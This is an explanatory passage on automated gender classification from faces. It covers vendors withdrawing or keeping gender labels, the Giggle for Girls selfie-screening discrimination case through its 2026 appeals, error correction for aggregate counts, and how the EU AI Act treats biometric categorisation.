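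More data may help only up to a point, even for people whom one of the labels fits. In one experiment described earlier, training on pictures similar to the test pictures made a classifier much more accurate on women. Trans people could see similar gains where their faces differ from cisgender people's in ways a network can learn. But suppose 90% of the people with a certain appearance are women and 10% are men. A classifier given only the face will be most accurate if it labels them all female, and training it on more pictures in the same proportions will only make it more confident in that label.

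A developer could add a third label, but non-binary people have no common appearance. One agender person (someone who has no gender) wore a T-shirt reading "not cis" in their photograph. Amazon labelled them female and the other three services labelled them male. Scheuerman and colleagues warn that training software to recognise trans people could do more harm than good, because hostile governments might use it against them.

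### Google and Microsoft withdraw their labels

Cloud Vision, Google's image-labelling service for developers, stopped labelling people "man" or "woman" in February 2020 and switched to "person", according to a news report by Shona Ghosh that *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) cites. Google told developers that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance, and that the labels conflicted with its principle of not creating or reinforcing unfair bias. In the Instagram study, Cloud Vision had labelled a trans man with long hair, eyeliner and red lipstick "lady".

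Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its Face service would stop inferring gender, along with age, emotion, hair, makeup and some other attributes. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until the end of June 2023. Microsoft said such predictions could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Its classifier had mislabelled only 0.5% of the parliamentary portraits in August 2018, so poor results on them are unlikely to have been the reason for the withdrawal. Microsoft made an exception for its own accessibility products, such as an app that describes surroundings to blind people.

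Other companies kept their labels. In 2025, Amazon's developer guide for Rekognition still described the gender feature. Amazon warned in the guide that the feature bases its predictions on physical appearance and that customers should not use it to determine gender identity. It also advised against using the label for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services, and recommended it for aggregate statistics. The recommended use is narrower than the uses Amazon defended in its dispute with the auditors, but the warnings do not prevent customers from using the label on individuals.

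*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that gender was always binary in the tools it tested, including Clarifai's. One system gave the label "Sexy" only to people classified as female. General image labels can therefore also reflect gender, and a company may overlook them when it removes a gender classifier.

Withdrawing a dedicated feature also matters less now that general models can do the same job. In 2026 tests, Elobaid had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label volunteers by gender, six years after Google removed gender labels from Cloud Vision. Developers can run free classifiers on their own computers, where no company can withdraw them.

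### Selfie checks on a women-only app

Giggle for Girls, an Australian social app for women, used such labels to screen new users. Each had to upload a selfie, and another company's software judged whether the face was a woman's. LGBTQ Nation's *Trans woman wins case against social app that excluded her* (2024) identifies the supplier as Kairos, whose classifier had mislabelled 22.5% of darker-skinned women in the 2018 re-audit. According to a headline in the AI Incident Database, some critics said the app's software discriminated against women of colour.

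Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman whose birth certificate records her as female, joined Giggle in February 2021 after its software accepted her selfie. The Federal Court of Australia found in its 2024 trial judgment that Giggle had deliberately set the software to err towards admitting people. Such a setting also lets in more men. Giggle's staff could review accepted photographs later, and they removed a substantial number of people. Tickle lost full access in September or early October 2021, most likely after such a review. Giggle's founder, Sall Grover, probably carried it out herself.

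The software therefore did not exclude Tickle. The courts had to decide whether Giggle and Grover had discriminated against her because of her gender identity, not whether a company may use the software. Grover does not accept that anyone can change sex, and argued that Giggle was a lawful measure to promote equality between women and men.

The trial judge found indirect discrimination because Giggle had required users to look like cisgender women, which disadvantaged trans women. He awarded Tickle A$10,000. In *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), three appeal judges went further and found direct discrimination, both in removing her and in refusing to readmit her. They held that Giggle had acted on her gender-related appearance in the selfie, and that this was unlawful even if it did not know she was trans. They also held that a measure to promote equality between women and men does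 not excuse discrimination based on gender identity. They raised the award to A$20,000.

The High Court ended the case on 10 September 2026 by refusing to hear a further appeal (Watson, 2026, *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case*). If software had rejected Tickle because it classified her as male, the ruling on knowledge might have helped her, since software has no knowledge of who is trans either. But no court considered that situation here, and Giggle did not rely on the law's general exemptions, one of which covers services that only members of one sex can receive.

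### Counting women and measuring bias

The strongest case for keeping gender classification is its use in studying groups rather than individuals. *Refusal as Silence* (2024) explains that researchers increasingly use software to sort pictures on social media because there are too many to sort by hand. One team used DeepFace, a free program, to study how women and men appear in news reports about artificial intelligence.

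Errors matter less in such counts, because researchers can correct for them if they know the error rates. If everyone in the pictures is a woman or a man:

share labelled female = share of women × accuracy on women + share of men × error rate on men

Suppose that 40% of the people are women, and that the classifier labels 90% of women correctly and 2% of men wrongly. It will label 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 37.2% of the people female. A researcher who knows both error rates can recover the true share:

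(0.372 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.40

The correction fails if the error rates come from different kinds of pictures than the ones being analysed. Classifiers have done worse on older women, for example, so a television channel that began to show more of them could appear to show fewer women than it actually did. The method still counts every non-binary person as a woman or a man.

Measuring gender bias requires gender labels on the test pictures. Without them, a company cannot tell whether its face matching fails women more often. These labels need not come from a classifier. Sony asked the people in its benchmark for their pronouns. That is impractical for large sets of web photographs, so the Notre Dame researchers used a classifier instead.

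*Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) lists further uses, including advertising, and police searches in which a gender label reduces the number of faces to compare. Some of these uses have alternatives. Scheuerman and colleagues point out that a cosmetics company could look for makeup instead of women, and so also reach men who wear it. Keyes recommends using the gender that people state. This would not have worked for Giggle, which wanted to check its users' stated gender.

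### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not ban inferring gender from faces. It uses the term "biometric categorisation" for software that sorts people by their physical or behavioural data, and gives sex as an example of a category. It forbids using such systems to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Keyes had supported a campaign for an EU ban on detecting gender as well as sexual orientation, according to HOLO's *Os Keyes in Support of Banning Algorithmic Detection of Gender*.

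The Act also treats biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected" attributes as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These duties do not apply yet. It is unclear whether gender is one of these attributes. EU law protects people from discrimination by sex, which suggests that it is, but the Act's preamble refers here to the special categories in data protection law, which include ethnic origin and sexual orientation but not sex or gender.

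Whether or not gender counts as sensitive, organisations that use biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it, except in some law enforcement uses. An app like Giggle therefore could not check selfies secretly in the EU, and it would still have to follow discrimination and data protection law. The Act's definition of biometric categorisation excludes features that are a minor and technically necessary part of another service, such as a filter that lets shoppers see a product on their own face. The ban does not cover labelling lawfully acquired sets of face images, so developers may still sort pictures by apparent race to check whether a training set is balanced.
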